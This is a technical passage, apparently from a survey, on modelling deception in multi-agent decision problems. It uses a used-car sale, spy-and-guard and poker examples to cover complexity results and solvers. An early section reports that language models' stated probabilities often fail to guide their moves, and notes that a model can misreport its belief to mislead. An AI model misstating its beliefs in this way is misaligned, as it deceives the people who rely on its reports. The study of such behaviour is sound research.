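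The stated beliefs also had little visible effect on the moves. Joshi looked at 91 captures made on turns when the model had named at least two candidate squares. In 73.6% of them, the captured piece was on a square the model hadn't named, which is about the rate expected by chance. In one game the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the royal one. If we counted only wins, this game would look like a success at finding the secret. But a chess player has good reasons to capture pieces that are probably not royal, so a mismatch between belief and move isn't necessarily a mistake.

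### Is a stated probability a belief?

A model's stated probabilities may be a poor measure of its belief state. In a POMDP, the belief state summarises the agent's history and determines its action, and stated probabilities often seem to do neither. Two agents with the same POMDP model and the same history must hold the same belief, yet Joshi cites a study of the game Mafia in which asking a model again from the same frozen position changed its answer 34.8% of the time. Joshi also cites work in which models' bets and other actions frequently contradicted the confidence they had stated separately. Stating a probability is also an action, so a model with a reason to mislead can misreport its belief, just as a seller can misdescribe a car.

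The argument in favour is that even if a POMDP agent stores no belief and its policy maps histories directly to actions, the modeller can still describe it as acting on a belief if that predicts what it does. A stated probability is then evidence about this belief, as a person's answer to a question would be. A designer can also build an agent to act on the belief it states. Joshi describes a system in which one model writes down claims about the world with a degree of certainty for each, and a second model acts on that summary instead of the full history. Those claims serve as a belief state for choosing actions, even if they are badly calibrated.

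Under both answers, each agent needs separate tests of whether its stated beliefs are accurate and whether they influence its choices. A model can state well-calibrated probabilities and ignore them, or follow badly calibrated ones. To test influence, an experimenter can change the belief that the agent sees and check whether its choice changes. The distinction affects any measure of deception that relies on the listener's stated beliefs. If a model playing the buyer says that a bad car has a 30% chance of being good and then buys it, belief misalignment records a move from 0.4 towards the truth, even though the buyer's regret is 1.

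## Why multi-agent models are hard to solve

The car sale and most of its variations are small enough to solve by hand. Slightly larger problems can be too hard for any computer to solve, and some difficulties would remain even with infinitely fast computers.

### Counting policies

A deterministic policy gives an agent one action for every sequence of observations it might have seen. With O possible observations per step, there are O^(t−1) such sequences by the time the agent acts at step t. Over a horizon of T steps, this makes 1 + O + … + O^(T−1) situations, or (O^T − 1)/(O − 1). An agent with A actions therefore has

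A^((O^T − 1)/(O − 1))

deterministic policies. The table gives the numbers for two agents who each have two actions and two observations.

| Horizon | Situations per agent | Policies per agent | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would need about one second for horizon 4 and 146 years for horizon 5. (The formula leaves out the agent's own past actions, because a deterministic policy lets the agent work them out from its observations. Garrido-Merchán includes them, and so gets about 2 million policies at horizon 3 instead of 128.)

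The number of policies grows just as fast in the car sale. Suppose a buyer hears one word about each car, buys or declines, and then learns the car's condition either way. That buyer has 4 policies for one sale, 1,024 for two and about 4.4 trillion for three.

A large number of policies doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A single agent with two actions and two observations has 2.1 billion policies at horizon 5, but it can find the best one without comparing them all. It can work backwards through the 341 possible histories of actions and observations and pick the better action at each one, because the best action depends only on the agent's belief at that point. Two agents can't plan this way because the best action for one depends on what the other is about to do, which depends on observations the first agent hasn't seen.

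### Why a belief about the state is not enough

When the penalty for splitting up was 20, the two rescuers who had to choose between two doors did better by agreeing on a door in advance than by following their private signals.

Now suppose both rescuers receive the same signal. Following it averages 6, because they never split up. In both versions, a rescuer whose signal points to the left door believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is there. But the rescuer should follow the signal in one version and ignore it in the other, because the best choice also depends on what the other rescuer has seen.

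Each agent needs a joint belief about the state and the other agent's history. The number of possible histories grows with each step. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 possible observation sequences after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

This larger belief also depends on the other agent's policy. A seller must know when a buyer orders tests to work out how likely the buyer is to have read an unfavourable report. A single agent's belief doesn't depend on its policy, so a planner can calculate beliefs before choosing actions. With several agents, the planner needs the policies to calculate the beliefs, but it also needs those beliefs to choose the policies. Using a public belief state avoids this circular dependence but introduces other difficulties.

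### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description, in the worst case. They usually turn the problem into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any policy is worth at least some amount K. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use five classes of such questions:

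- **P**: a program can find the answer in polynomial time, for example in n³ steps for a description of length n.
- **NP**: a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take longer.
- **PSPACE**: a program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP**: a program can find the answer in exponential time, for example in 2ⁿ steps.
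- **NEXP**: a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is *hard* for a class if a program can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most theorists believe that P differs from NP and PSPACE, and that EXP differs from NEXP, but nobody has proved any of this. However, P is known to differ from EXP, so a NEXP-complete problem certainly cannot be solved in polynomial time.

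| Problem | Conditions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Finite horizon, or infinite with discounting | P-complete |
| POMDP | Finite horizon, shorter than the number of states | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | At least two agents, same horizon | NEXP-complete |
| POSG between two teams | At least two agents in each team, horizon equal to the length of the model's description | NEXP^NP-complete |
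| POMDP, Dec-POMDP or POSG | Infinite horizon | Undecidable |

The first two results come from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Solving a finite-horizon POMDP takes only polynomial memory because a program can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and reuse the same memory. It may still take exponential time because the tree has exponentially many branches.

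A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. No program can determine, for every POMDP with no last step, whether some policy reaches a given value. Discounting makes an approximate answer possible. If rewards are between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a program can ignore it. Garrido-Merchán notes that even approximation is undecidable for criteria without discounting, such as the long-run average reward.

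### What separation costs

The same argument about checking shows that the Dec-POMDP is in NEXP. A joint policy can be exponentially long, but once it is written down, a program can calculate its value in exponential time. To prove that the problem is also NEXP-hard, Bernstein and colleagues use a puzzle in which an n-by-n board must be covered with square tiles, following rules about which types can be neighbours. A short description can define an enormous board. For example, 31 binary digits are enough to specify one with about 10¹⁸ squares.

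Each puzzle becomes a problem for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random, shows one to each agent and asks each for a tile. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are neighbours and the tiles break a rule. To avoid any loss, they must agree beforehand on a complete and valid tiling. Finding out whether they have a policy that never loses reward is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

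The agents must be separated, much as police question suspects separately, because an agent who saw both squares could invent two tiles that fit together without having a tiling for the rest of the board.

The construction also has to stop the agents from lying about their squares. It makes them repeat their squares back, one binary digit at a time. The state records only one randomly chosen digit of each square, because recording both squares in full would make the model exponentially large. Neither agent knows which of its own digits is being checked, so any false report risks a penalty.

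Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem stays NEXP-complete even if the agents' observations together reveal the state exactly. The team then has all the information it needs, but that information is divided among the agents. In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2008) show that if each agent can react only to its latest observation, planning for a team is NP-complete, as it is for a single agent with the same limitation. Planning for a team becomes harder than planning for a single agent when policies can use the whole history.

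### Adding competition

Goldsmith and Mundhenk then consider two teams and ask whether the first has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. With deterministic policies and at least two agents on each team, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems a NEXP procedure can solve if it can also look up the answer to any NP question in one step. The extra difficulty comes from checking a proposed policy against every possible reply. In their version of the puzzle, the first team needs a valid tiling whose last row cannot serve as the first row of another valid tiling, while the second team tries to find such a continuation.

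Their result doesn't cover the car sale, which has only one agent on each side. They show that the one-against-one problem belongs to NEXP^NP, but not that it is as hard as the problem for larger teams. The proof needs at least two agents on each team because a lone agent would see all of its team's squares. The case was still open when Allen (2015) returned to it in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

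In Allen's version, the first team instead needs a positive expected reward only when its opponents also expect one, and at least one such outcome must be possible for the first team. Deciding whether the first team can meet this condition is NEXP^NP-complete, even with one agent on each side. Allen's condition also suits the car sale better. A buyer who never buys can deny the seller any gain, so no seller can meet Goldsmith and Mundhenk's condition. Under Allen's condition, the seller doesn't need to gain from that buyer, because the buyer gains nothing either.

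Competition is much less of an obstacle when everyone can see the state. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study zero-sum games in which two players see the state, move simultaneously and care about their average reward over an infinite number of steps. The problem of deciding whether such a game's value is above a threshold or clearly below it is in both NP and coNP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that a program can check quickly. Hidden information is a greater source of difficulty here than having an opponent, because approximating the best long-run average is undecidable even for a single agent who can't see the state.

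### When communication helps

If two teammates could truthfully tell each other everything they observed at every step, without penalty, they would always have the same information and so the same belief about the state. A planner could then treat them as one agent who chooses both actions, and the worst-case complexity would fall from NEXP to PSPACE.

The benefit of communication shrinks quickly if agents communicate less often. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for teams that share everything every K steps, in which the number of states to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. Between exchanges, each agent has to follow its own plan. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, there are 64 pairs of plans for a two-step gap and over a billion for a four-step gap.

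Letting agents communicate when each message reduces their reward doesn't change the worst-case complexity either. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* finds this for every class of problem it considers. The result is unsurprising for general Dec-POMDPs, because they include problems in which the penalty for a message is too large to make it worth sending.

A study of deception can't assume that messages are truthful. The buyer would learn the car's condition from the seller's word if every seller were honest, but learns nothing from it if every seller is an opportunist, and the messages still make the game larger. In the earlier count, letting each agent also send one of two words at every step raises its numbers of actions and observations from two to four each. At horizon 4, each agent then has about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ policies instead of 32,768.

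### Several equilibria, different amounts of lying

A model can have many equilibria, and more computing power doesn't determine which one to study. When half the sellers in the car sale are honest, 30% of all statements are false in the equilibrium with trade. There are also infinitely many equilibria without trade, in which opportunists make the word "good" so unreliable that the buyer ignores it.

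For example, opportunists might describe every car wrongly, which makes 50% of all statements false. Or they might call every good car bad and two thirds of the bad cars good, which makes 40% false. In the second case, a buyer who hears "good" believes the car is good with probability 0.5 and can decline. The share of false statements ranges from 40% to 50% across all the equilibria without trade.

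A solver that stops at the first equilibrium it finds could therefore return 30%, 40% or 50% for the same market. A modeller who wants to know how much lying is possible needs the whole range, which is usually harder to compute. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) illustrates this with correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends actions and no player gains by disobeying. In a stochastic game with a finite horizon, a program can easily find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last step, but finding the best one is harder.

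Even a full list of equilibria doesn't show which one real buyers and sellers would reach. The modeller needs another reason to choose one, such as evidence about how the traders learned to play or what was customary before. An equilibrium with less lying may be a better target for a designer, but traders aren't necessarily more likely to reach it.

### Beliefs about events that never happen

An equilibrium can also depend on what a player would believe after something that never happens. For example, even with the warranty that pays off only for sellers of good cars, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody offers a warranty and nobody buys, because the buyer would give a car with a warranty the same 0.4 chance of being good as any other car. Bayes' rule doesn't rule out that belief, since nobody ever offers a warranty.

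We can fill the gap by supposing that sellers occasionally offer a warranty by mistake. If they are equally likely to do so with good and bad cars, the buyer's belief that the car is good stays at 0.4 and the equilibrium without trade survives. If the mistake is more than 1.5 times as common with good cars, the belief rises above 0.5 and the buyer buys. The buyer's belief depends only on this ratio, however rare the mistakes are. A learning program that tries random actions during training also makes such mistakes, so its exploration settings can determine which equilibrium it reaches.

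Another approach, which economists call the intuitive criterion, is to ask who could gain from the unexpected action. Even if a warranty led to a sale, only the seller of a good car would gain from offering it. The buyer should therefore take an unexpected warranty as a sign of a good car, which rules out the equilibrium without trade. The criterion doesn't help with cheap talk, because sellers of good and bad cars would gain equally from an unexpected message.

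### The cost of nested models

The inside view avoids choosing an equilibrium, but solving an I-POMDP requires solving the other agent's problem as well. If an agent considers five models of the other, each of which contains five models of the first, and so on for four levels, there can be 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 problems to solve. Each may already be as hard as a POMDP.

The number of possible beliefs grows even faster than the number of problems. If a modeller rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, a level-0 buyer's belief that a car is good can take 11 values. A level-1 seller who knows the car's condition needs a distribution over those 11 values, of which there are 184,756. A level-2 buyer needs a joint distribution over the car's condition and the seller's belief, of which there are about 10⁴⁹.

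Most of these beliefs will never arise in a particular sale, but the modeller can't always tell in advance which ones will, because that depends on the policies the agents choose. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* cites a proof that, even without nested beliefs, no program can always compute the best response to an opponent that can follow any strategy.

### What worst-case results leave open

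A completeness result concerns the hardest problems in a class as they get larger, so it doesn't show that any particular problem is hard. Allen's question is NEXP^NP-complete in general, but it is easy in the car sale. A buyer can gain only by buying cars, and every purchase pays the seller. When half the sellers are honest, opportunists who call every car good satisfy Allen's condition, because the buyer can gain 0.1 per car by trusting the word "good".

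The hardness results also depend on how the modeller describes the problem. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that a program can solve a two-player zero-sum POSG in polynomial time if it is already written out as a tree. This is consistent with the hardness results because the tree can be exponentially larger than the original description. A modeller can still solve a short zero-sum game exactly if the tree fits in memory.

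A very short horizon or limited interaction between the agents can also make a Dec-POMDP easier to solve. Accepting a nearly optimal policy does not always help, since *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* cites a result that approximating the best joint policy can be as hard as finding it. But an approximation may work well on a particular problem, even if no method works well on all of them.

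Finally, the difficulty of computing an optimal policy doesn't protect buyers from simple lies. A seller can call every car good without computing anything, and will profit if the buyer has the wrong model of sellers.

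## Choosing a solution method

Even though the worst case is hard, solvers can exploit the structure of a particular game, such as one player who sees everything, actions that both players see, or fixed teams. If a two-player zero-sum game has a tree that fits in memory, a linear program can solve it directly. The main alternative is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which goes through the tree repeatedly and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better so far. The average of its policies approaches an equilibrium, and a variant called CFR+ is faster.

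Even on tiny problems, these methods soon become too slow as the number of steps grows. *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) tests both on Recycling Robot, a problem with four states and, for each player, three actions and two observations. The linear program solved the four-step version in 13 seconds but failed to solve the five-step version within an hour. CFR+ didn't complete a single pass through the five-step tree in that time.

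### When one player sees everything

Because the value of a zero-sum one-sided POSG depends only on the less informed player's belief, a solver can treat each step as a small game of its own, called a *stage game*, played at a known belief b. If player 1 is the less informed one and R is player 1's reward, the value satisfies

V(b) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of [ E(R) + γ Σ Pr(a₁, o) V(b′) ]

where the sum runs over player 1's actions a₁ and observations o. Here π₁ gives the probabilities of player 1's actions at this step, and π₂ gives the probabilities of player 2's actions in each state. The next belief b′ depends on π₂, because player 1 interprets each observation by asking in which states player 2 would have caused it. An action that player 2 would take in only one state therefore gives that state away, and player 2 pays for this in later steps.

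For example, suppose a spy wants files that are in one of two offices, A or B, and a guard doesn't know which. On each of two nights, the spy enters one office and the guard can watch one. The spy gains 1 for each night spent in the office with the files while the guard is watching the other, and the guard loses the same amount. Each morning, the guard learns which office the spy entered, but not whether it had the files.

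On the second night, the spy no longer has a reason to hide which office is the target and enters it, while the guard watches the office that is more likely to be the target. If the guard believes the target is office A with probability b, the spy gains min(b, 1 − b) on average.

Suppose the guard considers both offices equally likely, and the spy enters the right one on the first night with probability x. Whichever office the guard watches, the spy gains x/2 on average that night. The guard then believes with probability x that the spy wants the office the spy entered, so if x is at least one half, the spy gains 1 − x on average on the second night, for a total of 1 − x/2. A spy who goes straight to the right office gets 0.5, all of it on the first night. A spy who picks the first office at random gets 0.75, because the guard has learned nothing by the second night.

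The guard can't do better than this. If the guard picks an office at random on the first night, and on the second night has a 3/4 chance of watching the office the spy entered, the spy gets 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 by entering the right office first and 0 + 3/4 = 0.75 by entering the wrong one first.

Complete secrecy isn't always best. If the guard's initial belief in A is 0.4, a spy who always enters the right office gets 0.4, and one who reveals nothing gets at most 0.64. The best policy gets 0.7. It has the following probabilities, which are the unknowns in the linear program for the stage game:

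| | Enters A first | Enters B first |
|---|---|---|
| Wants A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wants B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The guard's belief in A rises to 0.5 if the spy enters A and falls to 0.25 if the spy enters B. The spy reveals only as much information as the extra files on the first night are worth.

### Searching between two bounds

A longer game has too many possible beliefs for a solver to work out a stage game at each one, so solvers keep upper and lower bounds on the value and tighten them where it matters. In the spy's game, any fixed plan for the guard has a worst-case loss for each kind of spy, so its average loss is a straight line in b. The guard can always use that plan, so the true loss is never above the line. The plan just described gives an upper bound of 0.75 at every belief.

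The solver gets a lower bound from beliefs where the loss is already known. Information can only help the guard, so the loss at an uncertain belief is at least the weighted average of the losses at the beliefs that information might lead to. The loss is 0 when the guard is certain of B and 0.75 at even odds, so at a belief of 0.4 in A it is at least 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Solving the stage game at that belief replaces the range from 0.6 to 0.75 with the exact value, 0.7.

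Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) applies this idea repeatedly. Horák and colleagues describe the steps for one-sided POSGs:

1. Start at the initial belief and solve the stage game, using the current bounds for everything that comes later.
2. Move to the next belief where the gap between the bounds most exceeds the permitted error. The permitted error grows with each step, because discounting makes later errors matter less.
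3. When the gap is small enough, go back along the path and improve both bounds at every belief on it.
4. Repeat from the initial belief until the gap there is below the chosen precision.

With discounting, the bounds converge on the value of the game, and the solver can stop at any time and report how far its answer could be from optimal.

In *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Horák and Bošanský (2016) presented an early algorithm of this family, which they claimed was the first that provably converges to the value of such a game with no last step. Their evader always knows where the pursuers are, while the pursuers have only a belief about the evader. They concede that evaders are rarely this well informed, but a pursuer seldom knows what the evader can see, and a policy's guarantee against the best-informed evader also holds against any other.

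Both sides must be able to randomise. In one example, a pursuer and an evader can each move to any of three places. If the evader sees the pursuer's move first, the evader always escapes. If they move at the same time and the pursuer chooses at random, the evader is caught with probability 1/3 in each round. An older approach, which lists every deterministic plan, has to keep all of them in this game, and their number grows exponentially with the number of rounds, whereas the new method needs one linear function.

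The main obstacle for HSVI is the number of states. In the game of the network attacker and the decoy, the state records which computers the attacker controls, so a network of n computers has 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states, or 262,145 for 20 computers. Horák and colleagues replace the full belief with the probability that the attacker controls each computer, which takes only 20 numbers. This loses information. For example, if each of two computers is compromised with probability one half, the attacker might control both or neither, or always exactly one. The solver uses whichever full belief is worst for the defender, so its answer never overstates what the defender can achieve. In their experiments, this lowered the value by less than 1% and let them solve games on far larger networks.

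The states can also be continuous. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) models a car that sees a pedestrian through a neural network, which labels the person as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross the road. The pedestrian sees everything and plays against the car. This assumption shows how badly the network's mistakes could turn out, but it is a weakness when the modeller wants to predict what people will do, because few pedestrians want to be hit.

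### Public belief states

If both players have private information, neither can work out the other's belief exactly. They can still agree on the *public belief state*, which is the distribution over possible states and private histories that would be believed by an outsider who knew both policies and saw only what both players saw.

Take a single car sale in which half the sellers are honest and opportunists always say "good". The seller says "good", and the buyer openly takes the car to a mechanic, who reports in private. The outsider believes:

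| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | 0.457 | 0.114 |
| Bad car | 0.086 | 0.343 |

The seller knows the row and the buyer knows the column. Both can compute the whole table, so it gives them a common starting point for planning the rest of the game.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a card game to show how private information can be removed from a game. Each of two players gets one card from a pack of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In the modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces a probability for every action with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. Both players can then update their beliefs about both cards. Neither player has private information in this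 version, and it is strategically the same as the original if everyone's policy is known anyway. However, it is a larger game, because a belief now takes 104 probabilities (52 for each player's card) and a single action takes 156 (three for each possible card).

A program needs these larger states because, in a game with private information, the value of an action can depend on how often a player chooses it. Brown and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. The best policy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against this policy, every choice is worth 0, so a chess-style program that looks one move ahead cannot work out the right proportions from those values.

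### Self-play with ReBeL

Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, learns the values of public belief states by playing against itself. It works as follows:

1. Starting from the current public belief state, it builds a tree of the next few moves.
2. It solves this small game with many rounds of CFR. Each round changes the policies, which changes the beliefs at the ends of the tree, and a neural network estimates the value of each private history under those beliefs.
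3. It uses the resulting values at the start of the tree as training examples for the network.
4. It moves to a public belief state at the end of the tree, sometimes after random actions so that the network also learns about unusual situations, and repeats the process until the game ends.

In two-player zero-sum games, with an idealised network and T rounds of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) per search, the error in the values is at most C/√T, where C depends on the game. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

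A real opponent doesn't announce a policy, so the program can't know the true public belief state. If it assumes that the opponent is using the policy it has just computed, its response can be exploited. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the search might estimate that the first player plays rock with probability 0.4001 and paper with probability 0.3999. The best response is then to play paper every time, which loses to an opponent who switches to scissors. ReBeL instead picks a CFR round at random and assumes that the opponent uses the policy from that round. Any one of its responses may be exploitable, but they average out to an approximate equilibrium.

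In results from 2020, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 0.069. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.) ReBeL took under two seconds per hand, although generating its training data used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each. Self-play was essential. In a simplified version of poker, a network trained on randomly generated beliefs learned nothing useful, since most of those beliefs never arise in play.

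ReBeL was less accurate than CFR run on the whole game tree in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game small enough to check both methods' solutions. With one six-sided die per player, an ideal opponent could gain up to 0.024 per game against ReBeL and 0.002 against CFR. But running CFR on the whole tree soon becomes impossible in larger games.

ReBeL works less well when the players have little public information. Its network needs an input for every private history that fits the public events. Brown and colleagues name Recon Chess, in which players see only small parts of the board, as a game where this is intractable. The guarantee also applies only to two players with opposed rewards, so it doesn't cover the car sale.

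### Planning over distributions of histories

For zero-sum games in which little or nothing is public, another approach is to imagine a planner who chooses both players' policies before the game starts. For each step, the planner picks a *decision rule* for each player, which gives the player's action probabilities for every private history. The planner sees nothing during play but can calculate the probability of each combination of state and private histories. This distribution, called the *occupancy state*, is enough to predict the next reward and the next occupancy state, so the planner can work backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP.

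The difficulty is turning the planner's answer into a policy that is safe for a player who doesn't know what the opponent has done. Delage and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails, and the second player, without seeing the choice, wins if the two differ. Once the planner has fixed a first player who chooses at random, every reply is equally good, including always choosing heads. But a second player who always chose heads would lose every time to a first player who noticed and chose heads too. Good play in the rest of the game therefore isn't enough, because the opponent might have behaved differently earlier.

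Delage and colleagues adapted HSVI to this setting and proved that it comes within any chosen error of an equilibrium in finite time. On their five test problems, which had two to four states, it usually met their 1% target only for two or three steps, or up to six in matching pennies. The linear program was faster whenever it could finish, but HSVI still gave an answer when the tree became too large for the linear program. After an hour on the five-step Recycling Robot, HSVI had narrowed the gap between what the two players' policies guaranteed to 10.7% of the largest possible gap.

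Later work separates the two players' plans. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) has each player track only its own decision rules and consider every occupancy state that the opponent's rules could have produced. The paper proves that this preserves the values and equilibria of the original game, and argues that earlier reformulations did not. Some, for example, assumed that both players announce their policies, so the solution could be exploitable when they don't.

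They solve the new game by *point-based value iteration* (PBVI), which computes values at a sample of distributions and extends them to nearby ones. The policy's *exploitability*, meaning how much worse than the game's value it can do against a best response, has a bound that shrinks as the sample gets denser. For a long game the bound approaches

4mδ / (1 − γ)²

where m is the largest possible reward in one step and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable distribution to the nearest one in the sample. The guarantee can be very loose. If m is 1, γ is 0.9 and δ is only 0.01, the bound is 4, although no policy can earn more than 10 in total.

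Measured exploitability was much lower. In a seven-step version of the tiger problem with an adversary, the best variant's exploitability rounded to 0.00, while HSVI ran out of time and CFR+ ran out of memory. Results were poor on some larger problems, such as a four-step pursuit on a two-by-two grid, where the three variants had exploitabilities of 37, 48 and 1. The solver also ran on ten-step problems, but measuring the exploitability of its policies there took too much computation, so their quality is unchecked.

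Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, avoid covering the whole space of distributions. Their algorithm (CPI) keeps one policy for each player. In each round, it

1. plays the two policies forward to find the occupancy states they lead to;
2. works back from the last step, using a linear program at each step to improve each player's decision rule against a worst-case opponent;
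3. moves each policy a small distance towards its improved version and adds a little random exploration.

The small steps stop the players from overreacting to each other. The policies converge to equilibria if the local improvements are exact, exploration covers enough of the game, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

The table gives exploitability on problems with two to four states. The value is the one that CPI found.

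| Problem | Steps | Value | CPI | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared radio channel | 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Shared radio channel | 100 | 1.06 | 0.03 | Out of time | 0.2 |
| Matching pennies | 50 | 10 | 0 | Out of time | 0.03 |
| Recycling Robot | 10 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Recycling Robot | 100 | 4.9 | 0.68 | Out of time | 2 |
| Tiger with an adversary | 10 | −1.97 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

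CPI took about a fifth as long as CFR+ on the 100-step radio channel and a third as long on the 100-step Recycling Robot. But CPI's exploitability on the Recycling Robot was still 14% of the value, and PBVI did slightly better than CPI on two of the ten-step problems. The exploitability figures are approximate. The version of CFR+ in this comparison groups equivalent histories, which makes it stronger than the version in the 2025 paper, so the two sets of CFR+ results aren't comparable.

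A hundred steps is a long game, but these worlds are smaller than even the single car sale, with its 17 states.

### Hidden teams

In games such as Mafia, most players want to work together but don't know who is on their side. Carminati and colleagues study how well the uninformed majority can do if it fixes its joint strategy and the informed minority then responds as harmfully as possible. They call the majority's best strategy under this assumption a *hidden-role equilibrium*.

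The minority has to know the majority's strategy. Otherwise the majority could make the problem trivial by agreeing on a secret password, having everyone send it in the first round, and exposing every player who didn't know it. An ordinary Nash equilibrium would also be a poor target, because a team can get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

The available channels affect both what the team can achieve and how hard the best strategy is to compute. A public announcement reaches the adversaries too. If the players can also talk privately in pairs, Carminati and colleagues can compute the value of the game exactly in polynomial time, provided that

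- the number of players is fixed;
- the adversaries make up less than half of the players;
- the adversaries coordinate perfectly, as if one person controlled them all.

The method starts by adding an imaginary mediator whom the honest players can trust. Honest players tell the mediator everything they know. The mediator doesn't know who is honest either, so it recommends an action to every player, and honest players follow the recommendation. Adversaries can lie to the mediator, but they expose themselves if they send a report that no honest player could have sent. This reduces the game to two sides, the mediator and the coordinated adversary, and a linear program can solve it.

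The players then replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol, in which they jointly calculate its recommendations without showing one another their private information. Such protocols work when more than half of the players are honest. In most other cases, including most games with only public messages, Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy is at least NP-hard or as hard as the corresponding problem of ruling solutions out. (If the players have limited computing power, they can use encryption to create private channels from a public one.)

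Carminati and colleagues used the method to solve complete versions of Avalon, a relative of Mafia, with five and six players. These games have more than 10⁵⁶ information sets, far too many to list, so the solution also depends on simplifications specific to Avalon. Solving a game shows what an ideally organised team could guarantee, but is less informative about people at a table, who don't run cryptographic protocols and may spot a liar by tone of voice.

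### Sampling and learning

I-POMDPs need other methods. A sampling planner represents the agent's belief by a list of examples, called *particles*. For a car buyer, each particle contains a car's condition, a model of the seller and what that seller believes about the buyer. After each step, the planner

1. predicts the other agent's action in each particle by solving or looking up that agent's model;
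2. samples the next state and what the other agent observes, and updates its belief;
3. weights each particle by how well it predicts what the planning agent has just observed;
4. draws a new list in proportion to the weights.

The planner then chooses an action by simulating possible futures from these particles and averaging the rewards. The amount of computation depends on the number of particles and simulations instead of the number of possible nested beliefs, so the planner can handle problems too large to solve exactly. The sampled belief approaches the correct one as the number of particles grows, but halving the standard error takes four times as many particles. If the correct probability that a car is good is 0.571, an estimate from 100 particles has a standard error of about 0.05, so it will sometimes fall below 0.5 and the buyer will wrongly decline.

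Rare deceivers are a bigger problem. If 1% of sellers use some unusual trick, 100 randomly drawn particles have a 37% chance of including no such seller. Reweighting can't bring back a missing type, so the buyer would never suspect the trick, even if the original prior allowed for it. The modeller can reserve some particles for rare but harmful types and give them smaller weights to correct for the oversampling. More sampling still can't correct a wrong model of the other agent.

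Multi-agent reinforcement learning needs only a simulator. Each agent plays many games, adjusting its policy towards whatever has earned more reward. With neural networks, the method can use images or text, and it can handle many players with any mixture of shared and opposed rewards. But because the other agents are also learning, a policy that works well against them now may do badly later. If each player of the modified rock-paper-scissors responded only to the other's latest choice, they would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, playing each a third of the time. Always playing rock would win an average of 1/3 of a point per round against that mixture. Responding to the average of all past play fixes this problem in two-player zero-sum games, but not in general.

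More training doesn't guarantee a better policy, and a rising reward may only mean that the other agents have become easier to beat. Carminati and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning work on hidden-role games has lacked theoretical guarantees and usually hasn't let the players communicate. Separate runs can settle on different conventions, so a modeller should train several times from different starting points and match agents from separate runs against each other.

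### Checking a solution

The most informative test of any method is to compute the best response to the policy it produces, with that policy held fixed. Delage and colleagues do this for both players of a zero-sum game by solving two POMDPs. Half the difference between the two best-response values is the average exploitability, which can therefore be calculated without knowing the value of the game.

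Suppose a solver for the spy's game at even odds returns a guard who picks an office at random each night and a spy who always enters the right one. The spy's best response to this guard earns 1, and the guard's best response to this spy limits the loss to 0.5, so the average exploitability is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. For the correct pair of policies, both best responses give 0.75 and the exploitability is 0. In games that aren't zero-sum, the modeller should instead report how much each player could gain by deviating. This gain is zero for every equilibrium of the car sale, including those without trade.

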